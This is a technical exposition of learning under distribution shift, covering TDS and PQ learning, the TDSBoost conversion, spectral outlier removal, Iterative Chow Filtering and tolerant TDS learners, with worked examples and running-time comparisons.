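TDSBoost balances the tests so that inputs from P and Q don't both move mostly in the same direction. Suppose a test votes for P on 80.1% of inputs from P and 79.9% of inputs from Q, which would move both kinds of input mostly to the right. TDSBoost changes a random 37.5% of the test's votes for P into votes for Q. Inputs from P then move right with probability 50.06%, and inputs from Q with probability 49.94%.

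After balancing, an input from P takes a random walk with a slight drift to the right, and an input from Q takes one with a slight drift to the left. The drift grows in proportion to the number of levels T, but the random scatter grows only with √T. If inputs from P move right with probability at least 1/2 + γ at every node, then

probability that an input from P ends in the left half ≤ e^(−2γ²T).

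The same bound holds for the probability that an input from Q ends in the right half. Both probabilities are at most ε once T reaches ln(1/ε)/(2γ²). For γ = 0.01 and ε = 5%, that takes about 15,000 levels. In TDSBoost, γ is of order 1/m, so T is of order m² · ln(1/ε).

Before building a test for a node, TDSBoost runs the TDS learner on the training and test inputs that reach the node. If the learner accepts in at least about 95% of runs, TDSBoost makes the node a final region and stores the majority vote of several accepting runs as its classifier. If the learner accepts less often, it rejects often enough for the hybrid argument to work, and the inputs move on to the next level.

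Accepting midway is therefore no longer a problem. Every test input ends in exactly one final region, so the errors in the regions add up to the total error under Q. If a region R contains a share Q(R) of the test distribution and its classifier has error ε there, the region adds at most ε · Q(R) to the total.

TDSBoost also stops at a node if the fraction of inputs from P that reach it, or the fraction from Q, is below about ε/T², because collecting enough samples there would take too long. There are only about T²/2 nodes, so even if all these rare cases go wrong, they add at most order ε to the errors or rejections.

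### What the learner does in each region

In a slightly simplified form, the result is a partition into three kinds of region:

- The TDS learner accepts. The PQ learner answers with the stored classifier.
- Nearly all inputs come from Q, meaning that P(R) ≤ ε · Q(R). The PQ learner abstains, which costs little because few training inputs lie there.
- Nearly all inputs come from P, meaning that Q(R) ≤ ε · P(R). The PQ learner gives every input the same label, such as positive. This label may be wrong, but few test inputs lie there.

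Adding up the regions gives the PQ guarantee. The rejection rate under P is at most ε times the total share of Q in the rejected regions, so it is at most ε. The selective error is at most ε from the accepted regions plus ε from the arbitrarily labelled ones, or 2ε in all. (In the full algorithm, regions on the last level need not satisfy these inequalities one by one. The random-walk bound limits their totals instead.)

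Suppose ε is 0.05 and there is one region of each kind:

| Region | Share of P | Share of Q | Action | Largest possible error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDS learner accepts | 0.60 | 0.39 | Answer with its classifier | 0.05 · 0.39 = 0.0195 |
| Nearly all inputs from Q | 0.02 | 0.60 | Abstain | 0 |
| Nearly all inputs from P | 0.38 | 0.01 | Answer positive | 0.01 |

The second region qualifies because 0.02 is less than 0.05 · 0.60 = 0.03, and the third because 0.01 is less than 0.05 · 0.38 = 0.019. The PQ learner rejects 2% of inputs from P and 60% of inputs from Q. Its selective error is at most 0.0295. Since it answers only 40% of test inputs, up to 7.4% of its answers may be wrong.

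If the TDS learner rejected the whole test set, the conversion still gives answers for 40% of the test inputs. To get an error of 5% within the accepted region, TDSBoost has to run the TDS learner with an error limit of 1.25%, because the majority vote can multiply the error bound by four.

The PQ definition allows every label in the third region to be wrong. That region contains 38% of P, so the classifier could do very badly on ordinary training inputs. The remedy described earlier, mixing inputs from P into the test sample in equal parts, works here too. Each region's share of the mixture is then at least half its share of P, so if ε is below 1/2, no region with training inputs can be of the third kind.

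The fraction of Q that the PQ learner rejects depends on the TDS learner. In the earlier threshold example, P is uniform on [0, 1], Q is uniform on [2, 3] and the true cut-off is 1/2. A TDS learner may accept this test set because the training data determine all its labels, and the resulting PQ learner then predicts a label everywhere. But the definition also allows a TDS learner that rejects every test sample it can distinguish from P. With that learner, TDSBoost only learns to tell test inputs from training inputs, and it abstains on nearly all of [2, 3].

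### The cost of the conversion

TDSBoost runs in polynomial time if the TDS learner does, but the polynomial is very large. For m = 1,000 and ε = 5%, m² · ln(1/ε) is about 3 million, so even with a constant factor of 1, the branching program could have 3 million levels and about 4.5 trillion nodes.

Klivans and colleagues state a running time of about m⁶ times that of the TDS learner, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε and δ. For m = 1,000, this is 10¹⁸ runs, which would take about 30 million years on a single processor at one millisecond per run. Counting the loops in the pseudocode gives a higher figure, since there can be about m⁴ nodes and finding a weak test for one of them can take about m⁴ runs.

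The finished classifier and selector also take a lot of computation to run. Each step through the branching program requires a run of the TDS learner, so labelling one new input can take millions of runs. The selector must store the learner's code, along with a training set and m − 1 other points for each test. The balancing step makes the selector random, so it may accept an input one time and reject it another.

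Some of this overhead arises because the conversion is designed for the weakest possible tests. In the wedge example, the advantage was 9.4 percentage points, far more than 1/m. *Adaptive Martingale Boosting* notes that Long and Servedio's original method cannot use such differences in quality, and presents a variant that can. TDSBoost extends the original method. As it stands, the conversion is useful for comparing what the two kinds of learner can do in polynomial time, but not for building a selector.

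### Hardness of distribution-free TDS learning

Before the 2026 theorem, researchers knew only the easy direction, that TDS learning is no harder than PQ learning. They did not know whether the option to reject the whole test set makes the problem fundamentally easier or, in particular, whether halfspaces had an efficient distribution-free TDS learner. The known hardness results for PQ learning did not settle this, because a TDS learner might have avoided the difficulty by rejecting the test set.

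TDSBoost turns any efficient distribution-free TDS learner for a class into an efficient PQ learner for that class. By the result of Kalai and Kanade described earlier, the class then also has an efficient reliable learner. All three tasks are equivalent, up to polynomial factors in running time and sample size.

Distribution-free TDS learning therefore inherits the hardness of PQ learning for conjunctions and halfspaces, under the same conjectures about PAC learning.

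The theorem applies even to TDS learners that work only for data with a margin. TDSBoost runs the TDS learner only on P restricted to regions, and if all training inputs are at least a certain distance from the boundary, so are those in any region. The earlier link between halfspaces with a margin and DNF formulas therefore holds for TDS learning too.

These results explain why the efficient TDS learners for halfspaces assume a Gaussian or similarly well-behaved P.

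The main theorem assumes noise-free labels, but Klivans and colleagues extend it to noisy labels in an appendix. The modified algorithm abstains at a node as soon as the node's share of P is at most η times its share of Q. So in every region where the algorithm still uses the TDS learner's classifier, the share of Q is less than 1/η times the share of P, up to estimation error. This limits how much weight the training noise can have under Q. The resulting PQ learner has a rejection rate of order η + ε and an error of order λ/η + ε.

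Rejectron also converts a learner that never abstains into a PQ learner, but it requires exact empirical risk minimization (ERM). In the conversion for noisy labels, the TDS learner's error may be a constant multiple of λ, and its classifier does not have to belong to C.

### Why a fixed training distribution is different

The equivalence does not carry over to learners designed for a single P, such as the standard Gaussian. The easy direction still holds, but the other direction relies on TDSBoost, which runs the TDS learner on P restricted to a region, and a restricted Gaussian is no longer Gaussian.

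For example, suppose a region consists of the inputs with x₁ > 0. The average of x₁ under P is 0, but within the region it is about 0.8. A TDS learner that compares the test inputs with the moments of a standard Gaussian will reject in this region, even if the training and test inputs there have the same distribution, so it never supplies a classifier. Its rejections do not yield a weak test either, because it rejects inputs from P as readily as inputs from Q. The argument for the distribution-free case requires completeness in every region, but a learner for Gaussian inputs is guaranteed to be complete only on the whole Gaussian.

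Whether some other conversion works for a fixed P is still an open question. Klivans and colleagues mention constant-depth circuits as a case where the two frameworks may differ. These circuits combine bits through a fixed number of layers of logical gates, and DNF formulas have two layers. For uniformly distributed bit strings, they had an efficient TDS learner for these circuits but knew of no efficient PQ learner.

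Chandrasekaran and colleagues have closed that gap with a PQ learner that runs in quasipolynomial time, such as d^(log d), which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. They still describe PQ learning as the stronger framework. That may be true for a fixed P, although nobody has proved a separation. In the distribution-free setting, PQ learning is stronger only in the sense that converting from TDS learning adds a large polynomial factor.

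## Filtering test points with polynomials when the training distribution is known

Without assumptions about P, a PQ learner has to search the function class for functions that fit the training labels but disagree with its classifier on many test points. This search appears to be hard for conjunctions and halfspaces. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2026 search over polynomials instead. They assume that P is a well-behaved distribution, such as the standard Gaussian or the uniform distribution on bit strings, and they reject test points at which some polynomial takes values that are very rare under P.

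A polynomial of degree k in d variables is a weighted sum of products of at most k coordinates. There are roughly d^k such products, so linear algebra or convex optimization can search all these polynomials in time polynomial in d^k. Both algorithms identify individual points to remove, whereas the moment test for TDS learning can only reject the whole test set.

Both algorithms need a distribution P under which low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their usual size. Chandrasekaran and colleagues require P to be hypercontractive, meaning that there is a constant A such that, for every polynomial p of degree k and every t ≥ 2,

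average of |p|^t under P ≤ (A·t)^(t·k) · (average of |p| under P)^t.

Gaussians, uniformly random bit strings and all log-concave distributions have this property. A log-concave distribution is one whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the uniform distribution on an interval. The condition lets the learner estimate averages of polynomials from samples, and it makes an extreme value good evidence that a point did not come from P. The learner does not need a formula for P, because both algorithms work from a sample of training inputs.

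### Removing points where a polynomial is too large

Goel and colleagues drop the requirement that the accepted test points match the moments of P. They only require that no low-degree polynomial has a much larger mean square on the accepted points than under P. Their filter, called spectral outlier removal, takes a degree k and a number α between 0 and 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Among all polynomials of degree at most k whose mean square under P is at most 1, find the polynomial p with the largest mean square on the remaining test points. (Removed points count as zeros in this average.)
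2. If this mean square is at most about 50/α, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest threshold τ for which the share of test points that remain and have p(x)² > τ is at least 10/α times the probability of p(x)² > τ under P. Remove these test points and return to step 1.

Before the first round, the filter also removes every point at which some polynomial with mean square at most 1 has a squared value above 4d^(3k)/ε. Such points are very rare under P, and even a few of them could distort the estimates.

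The selector rejects a new input if it falls into any of the removed regions. With probability at least 1 − δ, it has two properties:

- For every polynomial p of degree at most k, the average of p(x)² under Q, with rejected inputs counted as zero, is at most 200/α times the average of p(x)² under P.
- The rejection rate under P is at most α · (total variation distance between P and Q) + ε/2.

A smaller α reduces the rejections but allows larger values on the accepted points.

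As long as the loop continues, step 3 can find a threshold. The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral, over τ ≥ 0, of the probability that the quantity exceeds τ. If, at every τ, the test points exceeded the threshold less than 10/α times as often as inputs from P, their mean square would be less than 10/α times the mean square under P. Even with an allowance for sampling error, this bound is about 22/α, so the loop would already have stopped.

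The choice of threshold also keeps the rejection rate low. Every cut removes a share of the test points at least 10/α times as large as the share of P it removes. Each test point can leave the set only once, so all the cuts together remove at most a fraction α/10 of P. More precisely, ignoring sampling error and the preliminary step,

rej_P ≤ (α/10) · rej_Q ≤ (α/10) · (rej_P + total variation distance),

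and solving for rej_P gives a bound below α times the distance. When P = Q, only the small term ε/2 remains.

Step 1 uses an eigenvector computation to search over infinitely many polynomials. A vector of weights, one for each product of coordinates, determines each polynomial. The polynomial's mean square on the test points and its mean square under P are both quadratic functions of that vector. The leading eigenvector of a matrix built from these two functions gives the polynomial with the largest ratio of the first to the second. The word "spectral" in the method's name refers to this step.

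The number of cuts must not grow with the sample size, because a selector with too many cuts could fit the test sample but fail on new inputs from Q. Goel and colleagues track the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. There are at most about d^k eigenvalues, so the largest is at least about 1/d^k of the sum. Each cut removes more than half of that largest eigenvalue's contribution, so the sum shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time, and the loop stops after about d^k rounds, up to a factor of k and logarithmic factors.

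The method comes from research on learning from corrupted training data. The earlier analysis assumed a limit on the fraction of outliers, and its bound on the polynomials grew with their degree. Goel and colleagues removed both the limit and the dependence on degree. Their filter works even if nearly all the test points are outliers. A PQ learner needs this because Q can be any distribution.

### An example with half the test points at 10

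Let P be the standard normal distribution. Let Q put half of its mass on the point x = 10 and distribute the other half according to P. The total variation distance between P and Q is then 1/2. Let α = 5% and k = 2. This example ignores sampling error and omits the preliminary step, which would already remove a point as extreme as 10.

In the first round, the polynomial with the largest mean square on the test points is approximately

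p(x) = 0.70x² + 0.14x − 0.69.

The polynomial p has mean square 1 under P, but p(10)² is about 5,000. The mean square of p on the test points is therefore about 2,500, well above the limit of 50/α = 1,000.

The filter now needs a threshold that test points exceed at least 200 times as often as inputs from P do. Half of the test points lie at 10, so a threshold qualifies if inputs from P exceed it with probability at most 0.25%. The smallest such threshold is about 33, and with it the filter removes all points above 2.94 or below −3.14.

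This cut removes every test point at 10 and 0.25% of the others. Its rejection rate under P is also 0.25%, well within the 2.5% that the guarantee allows for a distance of 1/2. The remaining test points are distributed like P but make up only half of the original sample, so no polynomial has a mean square above 1/2, and the loop stops.

The filter rejects some ordinary inputs, such as 3, because it uses the smallest threshold that satisfies the condition. A threshold just below 5,000 would have removed the points at 10 while rejecting almost no inputs drawn from P.

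The degree of the polynomials determines how many bad points can stay in the test set. With α at 5%, the loop allows a mean square of up to 1,000, which gives the following limits on the share of test points at 10:

| Degree k | Largest possible value of p(10)² | Share of test points at 10 that the loop accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Any share |
| 2 | About 5,000 | Up to 20% |
| 3 | About 162,000 | Up to 0.6% |
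| 4 | About 3.8 million | Up to 0.03% |

If all training labels are negative, the true cut-off might be at 9, and every accepted point at 10 would then be an error. A learner that must keep its selective error low therefore needs a higher-degree polynomial, which increases its running time.

### Halfspaces under a Gaussian

Goel and colleagues used the filter to build a much faster PQ learner for general halfspaces under a Gaussian P. The learner first checks how often each label occurs in the training sample. If both labels are common enough, it estimates the boundary and rejects the points on which two halfspaces close to the estimate disagree. This rejection rule extends the double wedge described earlier to boundaries that do not pass through the origin, and it needs no test inputs.

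If nearly all the labels are the same, the boundary is far from the origin in an unknown direction. The learner then gives every input the common label and uses the filter, with α = ε/2, to decide which inputs to reject. Let v be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and T the boundary's distance from the origin. Every error lies beyond the boundary, where (v·x)^(2k) is at least T^(2k). This quantity is the square of a polynomial of degree k, and its average under P is 1 · 3 · 5 · … · (2k − 1). The first property of the filter therefore gives

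selective error ≤ (400/ε) · (1 · 3 · 5 · … · (2k − 1)) / T^(2k).

For ε = 1% and T = 10, the bound is 4.2% with degree 4 and 0.38% with degree 5. As with the moment test, the learner does not need to find v.

For a boundary at this distance, the moment test for TDS learning needed only products of four coordinates. The PQ learner needs polynomials of degree 5, whose squares contain products of ten coordinates, because the filter's bound is weaker than the bound from matching moments by a factor of 400/ε. For boundaries closer to the origin, a degree proportional to log(1/ε) is enough, and the whole algorithm runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)), as the TDS learner does.

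The learner also works when the adversary replaces only some of the honest test points. The filter falsely rejects at most α times the number of replaced points, plus a fraction ε/2 of the test set. If a spammer replaces 30% of the images, α is 5% and ε is 1%, false rejections make up at most 2% of the test set. In the disagreement-based case, the rejected region has little mass under P, so the learner again rejects few honest points.

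### Why low training error carries over

For decision trees or intersections of halfspaces, the learner usually cannot describe the uncertain inputs as directly. In these cases, Goel and colleagues fit a polynomial p̂ of degree k to the ±1 training labels by least squares and classify inputs by its sign, as in the general moment test. They run the filter separately, without the labels.

The polynomial p̂ is close to the labelling function f under P, but might be far from f on inputs that are rare under P and common under Q. The filter cannot rule this out directly, because it controls the squares of polynomials and f − p̂ is generally not a polynomial.

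Sandwiching polynomials solve this problem. They are two polynomials of degree at most k, p_down and p_up, with

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x.

L2 sandwiching also requires the average of (p_up − p_down)² under P to be at most a small number σ, while L1 sandwiching only requires the average of p_up − p_down to be small.

For the boundary at distance 10, let f be 1 where v·x > 10 and 0 elsewhere. Then p_down = 0 and p_up = (v·x/10)⁴ sandwich f, since p_up is never negative and is greater than 1 beyond the boundary. Under a Gaussian P, the average gap between the two polynomials is 0.0003 and the average squared gap is about 0.000001.

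With L2 sandwiching, the proof that the training error carries over takes three steps, here for noise-free labels and without sampling error:

1. Wherever the sign of p̂ is wrong, f and p̂ differ by at least 1. The selective error is therefore at most the average of (f − p̂)² over Q, with rejected inputs counted as zero.
2. This average is at most twice the average of (f − p_down)² plus twice the average of (p_down − p̂)². Since f lies between the two sandwiching polynomials, (p_up − p_down)² can replace (f − p_down)² in the bound. Both terms are now squares of polynomials, so the filter limits each to 200/α times its average under P.
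3. Under P, the first square averages at most σ. The second averages at most 4σ, because p_down and p̂ are both close to f: p_down by sandwiching, and p̂ because it fits the training labels at least as well as p_down does.

Adding these terms gives a selective error of at most 2,000σ/α. With α = η/2, the rejection rate stays below η and the selective error below ε if σ is at most εη/4,000. For limits of 10% on both, this condition requires σ to be at most 0.0000025.

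The degree needed for this accuracy determines the running time. On uniformly random bit strings, a degree proportional to log(s/(εη)) is enough for decision trees with s leaves, so the PQ learner for these trees runs in time d^O(log(s/(εη))).

For other classes, better sandwiching polynomials directly give faster learners. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) improves them for classes such as functions of m halfspaces, whose label depends only on which side of each of m hyperplanes the input lies. Under a Gaussian P and for a fixed accuracy, the paper reduces the degree for these functions from exponential in m to about m⁵, and for intersections of m halfspaces from about m⁶ to m³.

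To construct p_up, Klivans and colleagues first move the boundary of the positive region slightly outwards. They then replace the jump between the two labels with a gradual change between the old and new boundaries. The resulting function is never below f and differs from it only in a thin strip with little mass under P. Because the function changes gradually, a polynomial can approximate it closely inside a large ball around the origin.

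Outside the ball, this polynomial might fall below f. The construction therefore adds a second polynomial that is tiny near the origin and outgrows the first outside the ball, so the sum is at least f everywhere. The Gaussian has so little mass far from the origin that the second polynomial adds little to the average gap. The construction of p_down is symmetric.

### Iterative Chow Filtering

For DNF formulas and constant-depth circuits, the best known degree is much higher when the average squared gap must be small, not just the average gap. A gap of 1,000 on one input in a million adds only 0.001 to the average gap but 1 to the average squared gap. On uniformly random bit strings, a theorem by Braverman shows that circuits of size s and constant depth have L1 sandwiching polynomials whose degree is a power of log s. The best known degree for L2 sandwiching grows roughly with √s, and that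 bound is known only for formulas.

Iterative Chow Filtering, the method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, needs only L1 sandwiching. The earlier proof used squares because the square of a polynomial is a polynomial, but its absolute value is not. The new method avoids squares by including the trained classifier h in the filter. From here on, h and f each take the value 1 or 0.

The method is named after the Chow parameters of h, which are the averages of h(x) times products of the coordinates of x. Earlier work showed that L1 sandwiching is enough for TDS learning if both the Chow parameters of h and the ordinary moments match between P and Q. A PQ learner cannot require such a match. In the earlier example, where P is uniform on [−1, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 1], no selector that rejects little of P can achieve it.

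Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore require only an upper limit. Let s(x) be 1 if the selector accepts x and 0 otherwise, and let R be a number greater than 1. For every polynomial p of degree at most k that is never negative, up to a small additive error,

average of h·p·s under Q ≤ R · (average of h·p under P),

average of (1 − h)·p·s under Q ≤ R · (average of (1 − h)·p under P).

In the example, both inequalities hold with R = 2 and no rejections, because no input is more than twice as likely under Q as under P.

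The first inequality applies only to inputs that h labels positive, and the second only to those that h labels negative. Slice-and-Dice, the distribution-free algorithm described earlier, also handles these two groups separately.

### The transfer lemma

These two inequalities are enough to carry the training error over to the accepted test points. Adding up the false positives and false negatives among these points gives

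selective error = average of h·(1 − f)·s under Q + average of (1 − h)·f·s under Q.

Since p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up, replacing 1 − f with 1 − p_down and f with p_up can only increase the right-hand side. Neither replacement is ever negative, so the two inequalities apply. The selective error is therefore at most R times

average of h·(1 − p_down) under P + average of (1 − h)·p_up under P.

Putting f back in place of the two polynomials changes each average by at most the average gap between p_up and p_down. What remains is the ordinary error of h under P. Without the small additive error, the result is

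selective error ≤ R · (error of h under P + 2 · average gap).

If R = 10, h errs on 0.2% of inputs from P, and the average gap is 0.1%, then the selective error is at most 4%. The learner does not know f, so it does not know p_down or p_up, but it does not need to because the filter's guarantee holds for any fixed pair of polynomials of the right degree.

### How the filter enforces the condition

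The learner first trains h by L1 polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the labels with the smallest average absolute error and then turns it into a classifier with a threshold. The filter then repeats these steps, once more after a preliminary removal of extreme points:

1. For each of the two weights, h and 1 − h, consider the polynomials p for which the weighted average of |p| under P is at most about ε/R. Find the polynomial and the weight with the largest weighted average of p on the remaining test points.
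2. If this average is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest threshold τ for which the share of test points that remain and have a weighted |p(x)| above τ is at least R times the corresponding probability under P, plus a small margin Δ. Remove these points and return to step 1.

When the loop stops, every suitable polynomial satisfies the condition. Any polynomial whose average under P is larger than ε/R can be scaled down until that average equals ε/R. Its average on the accepted test points is then at most ε, which is R times its average under P. Scaling it back up multiplies both averages by the same factor, so its average on the accepted points is still at most R times its average under P.

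Step 1 now uses absolute values instead of squares, so it is no longer an eigenvector problem. It is still a convex optimization problem, which the learner can solve in time polynomial in the sample sizes and d^k. Each cut removes at least a fraction Δ of the original test sample, so there are at most 1/Δ cuts.

The same argument as before bounds the rejection rate. Every cut removes at least R times as much of the test sample as of P, and all the cuts together remove at most the whole test sample, so they reject at most a fraction 1/R of P. The preliminary step and sampling error raise this bound to (1 + ε)/R, so a user who wants a rejection rate of at most η sets R slightly above 1/η. A second bound, proportional to the distance between P and Q, helps with accepting slightly shifted test sets.

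Suppose P is uniform on [−1, 1], h is 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 elsewhere, and Q now puts half of its mass at x = 3 and spreads the other half evenly over [0, 1]. Let R be 10. The average of h(x)·x⁴ is 0.1 under P and 40.6 under Q, which violates the condition. If the search returns a multiple of x⁴ with weight h, step 3 removes every point above about 0.89. This rejects 55.6% of Q and 5.6% of P, a ratio of 10. The filter keeps the other test points, although they are all nonnegative and do not match P's moments.

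The full theorem requires an average gap of at most εη/8 between the sandwiching polynomials. Unlike the result of Goel and colleagues, it sets no limit on the size of their coefficients. This matters for functions of several halfspaces under log-concave distributions because the known sandwiching polynomials for them may have very large coefficients. With noisy labels, the same lemma gives extra error terms that depend on λ and on the best possible training error.

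### Running times before and after

The table compares running times for PQ learning with noise-free labels. The limits on error and rejections are constants in every row except the first. A polynomial threshold function labels an input by the sign of a polynomial. For example, one of degree 2 can label points by whether they lie inside an ellipse.

| Class | Training distribution P | Before | After | Method |
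|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian | Exponential in a power of d | d^O(log(1/ε)) | Spectral outlier removal |
| Functions of m halfspaces | Gaussian | d^(exp O(m)) | d^Õ(m⁵) | Spectral outlier removal with better sandwiching polynomials |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Log-concave, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction | None known | Polynomial in d | Iterative Chow Filtering |
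| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform bit strings | d^Õ(√s) | d^O(log² s) | Iterative Chow Filtering |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform bit strings | d^(√s · (log s)^O(t)), for formulas only | d^((log s)^O(t)) | Iterative Chow Filtering |
| Polynomial threshold functions of constant degree | Gaussian | Exponential in a power of d | Polynomial in d | Iterative Chow Filtering |

(The notation Õ hides logarithmic factors.)

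The results for DNF formulas show how much the assumption about P helps. For arbitrary P, PQ learning appears to be hard even for conjunctions. When P is uniform over bit strings, the new algorithm PQ learns DNF formulas of size polynomial in d in quasipolynomial time. This essentially matches the 1993 result of Linial, Mansour and Nisan for ordinary learning without distribution shift.

The improvement appears only for large formulas. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring constants and hidden logarithms, the exponents √s and log² s are equal at s = 65,536. At s = 1,000,000, they are 1,000 and about 400, and a running time of d^400 is still impractical.

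A running time that is polynomial in d can still have an enormous exponent. For degree-2 polynomial threshold functions under a Gaussian, the sandwiching polynomials have degree about 1/(εη)⁸. When ε and η are both 10%, that is 10¹⁶, and the exponent in the learner's running time is of this order. For functions of several halfspaces under log-concave distributions, the exponent is itself exponential in a power of 1/(εη). For DNF formulas and constant-depth circuits, the degree grows much more slowly, only with log(1/(εη)).

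### Whether sandwiching is necessary

In early 2026, Klivans and colleagues still listed as open whether L1 sandwiching suffices for PQ learning. Iterative Chow Filtering has since shown that it does, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning needs sandwiching polynomials. There is evidence that ordinary agnostic learning essentially needs polynomial approximation to reach near-optimal error efficiently, but no comparable evidence that efficient PQ learning needs sandwiching.

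Sandwiching does not always give the fastest learner. For halfspaces under a Gaussian P, the general method based on L2 sandwiching takes time d^Õ(1/ε⁴) when both limits equal ε. With noise-free labels, the specialized learner above takes only d^O(log(1/ε)), and the double wedge gives an algorithm polynomial in d and 1/ε for halfspaces through the origin.

Convex sets that depend on only m directions show a similar difference in TDS learning. According to Klivans and colleagues, sandwiching gives a TDS learner that runs in time d^poly(m/ε). If the labels are noise-free and the positive region is not too small, an earlier algorithm takes poly(d) · 2^poly(m/ε), so the exponent of d does not grow with m. It finds the relevant directions, divides the space they span into a grid, and checks that each cell contains about as much of Q as of P.

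## Accepting test sets with a small shift

A TDS learner is guaranteed to accept a test set only if it comes from exactly the training distribution, which hardly ever happens. The learner may therefore reject a test set over a shift far too small to affect its accuracy. Goel and colleagues point out that the moment test described earlier, when run at degree k, can reject a distribution Q whose total variation distance from P is only ε/d^O(k).

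Suppose P is the standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions and the learner compares fourth moments. A recording fault sets the first coordinate to 30 in one test input out of 10,000. The distance between P and Q is at most 0.0001, so the fault can raise any classifier's error by at most 0.01 percentage points. But because 30⁴ is 810,000, the fault raises the average of x₁⁴ from 3 to about 84, and the learner rejects the whole set.

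Some shifts are too small for any test to detect. If the distance between P and Q is θ, one can produce a sample from Q by drawing points from P and replacing a fraction θ of them on average. When the learner uses m test points and θ is far below 1/m, the sample probably contains no replaced point, and the learner accepts as it would for P. For the moment test, however, m is d^O(k), so this argument covers only tiny shifts.

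A test that counts doubtful points is less fragile. In the earlier halfspace example, about 64 of 10,000 points from P fall in the wedge around the estimated boundary, and the learner accepts up to 150. A shift of half a percent adds at most 50 points on average, which keeps the count below the limit. To withstand a shift of 2%, the learner could raise the limit to 300, since the average count would be at most about 64 + 200 = 264. An attacker would then have to move about 240 points into the wedge to force a rejection, instead of about 90. But up to 3% of an accepted test set could have wrong labels, instead of 1.5%.

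### What tolerance requires

Goel and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2024, which keeps the same soundness condition but makes completeness stricter. A TDS learner with tolerance θ must accept with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most θ.

Setting θ = 0 gives the original definition. A larger θ also makes a rejection more informative, because with high probability a shift of θ or less does not cause one.

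The term comes from property testing, where an algorithm examines a small part of a large object and decides whether the object has some property or is far from having it. In 2006, Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced tolerant testers, which must also accept objects that nearly have the property.

Goel and colleagues report that all existing tolerant testers for distributions over d-dimensional inputs need time and samples exponential in d. Even testing without tolerance is hard. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, recall that it takes about 2^(n/2) samples to tell whether a distribution on n-bit strings is uniform or far from uniform in total variation, which is about 10¹⁵ samples for 100 bits. On continuous domains, no finite number of samples is enough without further assumptions.

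A tolerant TDS learner avoids this difficulty because it does not have to decide whether Q is near or far from P. It must reject only if its own classifier would do badly on Q. For example, let P be uniform over all n-bit strings and Q uniform over a random half of them. The distance between them is 1/2, and a distribution tester needs about 2^(n/2) samples to detect it. A TDS learner may accept without detecting it, since any classifier's error under Q is at most twice its error under P. If θ is below 1/2, the learner is also allowed to reject.

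The learner only has to estimate the share of test points in one particular region, such as the wedge or the region that a filter removes. Estimating a single probability to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples in any dimension. Finding a suitable region is the difficult part, and it relies on assumptions about P and the class C.

### The price of tolerance

A learner that must accept slightly shifted test sets must also label inputs whose labels it cannot infer from its training data. A short derivation shows how much error this adds, even when the labels are noise-free.

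Let P be uniform on [0, 1], with all training labels positive. Let Q put probability θ on the single input 1.5 and distribute the rest like P. The distance between P and Q is θ, so the learner has to accept. The true cut-off could be 1, which makes the input 1.5 negative, or 2, which makes it positive. As in the earlier threshold example, the learner cannot tell from the samples which cut-off is correct. The errors of any classifier under the two cut-offs add up to at least θ, so one of them is at least θ/2.

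The same bound holds for every P and every class that contains two functions that agree wherever P has mass and disagree on some other input.

To reach an error of θ/2 here, a classifier must toss a coin each time it sees the input 1.5. A classifier that gives each input a fixed label is either right or wrong on the whole share θ, so its error is at least θ for one of the two cut-offs. The learner could pick the fixed label at random, but it would still pick the wrong one half the time. Goel and colleagues' definition requires fixed labels, so at θ = 2% no learner can guarantee an error below 2%, whereas the minimum with coin tosses is 1%.

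This minimum is easy to reach when the shift is small. If P and Q are within θ of each other, any classifier's error under Q is at most θ above its error under P. But the learner cannot determine that the shift is small, and it must also avoid accepting test distributions far from P on which its classifier fails.

### How close the known learners come

The simplest tolerant learner comes from a PQ learner with selective error γ and rejection rate η. The user converts it as described earlier, but raises the limit on rejected test points by θ. If the distance between P and Q is at most θ, the test set then passes, because the selector rejects at most a fraction η + θ of Q. If any test set passes, the selector rejects at most η + θ + ε of Q, where ε allows for sampling error, so the classifier's error is at most

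γ + η + θ + ε.

With θ = 2% and the other three terms at 0.5% each, the bound is 3.5%. When labels are noise-free, the user can reduce these three terms as far as data and computing time allow, and the bound approaches θ.

In the distribution-free setting, TDSBoost, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues, can turn even a TDS learner that rejects at the slightest shift into a PQ learner, which then yields a tolerant TDS learner. Tolerance therefore adds only a polynomial factor to the running time, although a very large one. TDSBoost does not work for a fixed P such as the Gaussian, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that some TDS learners for special classes still have no tolerant version.

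Goel and colleagues also use their spectral filter directly. They set its parameter α to 1, so that it may remove a fraction of P about equal to the distance between P and Q. The learner accepts if the filter removes at most slightly more than 2θ of the test distribution. One θ allows for the shifted points, and the other for ordinary points that the filter also removes. The error on the remaining points is small, and the total error is at most 2θ + ε.

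This bound is weaker than the one from a PQ learner, but the method can be much faster. A PQ learner based on the same filter needs sandwiching polynomials with an average squared gap of order ε·η, while the direct method needs only order ε. For halfspaces under a Gaussian, the direct method takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), and this PQ learner takes d^Õ(1/ε⁴) when η = ε. For noise-free halfspaces, the specialized PQ learner is faster than both. Values of α between 0 and 1 give intermediate bounds, where the filter removes at most about (1 + α)θ of Q but the polynomials must be more accurate by a factor of 1/α.

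Iterative Chow Filtering offers a similar choice through its parameter R. Each cut removes at least R times as much of the test distribution as of P. If the distance is at most θ, then, ignoring sampling error,

rej_P ≤ rej_Q / R ≤ (rej_P + θ) / R.

Solving for rej_P gives at most θ/(R − 1), so the filter removes at most θ + θ/(R − 1) = Rθ/(R − 1) of Q. The learner uses this value, plus a small margin, as its limit for acceptance. Its error is at most

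Rθ/(R − 1) + ε.

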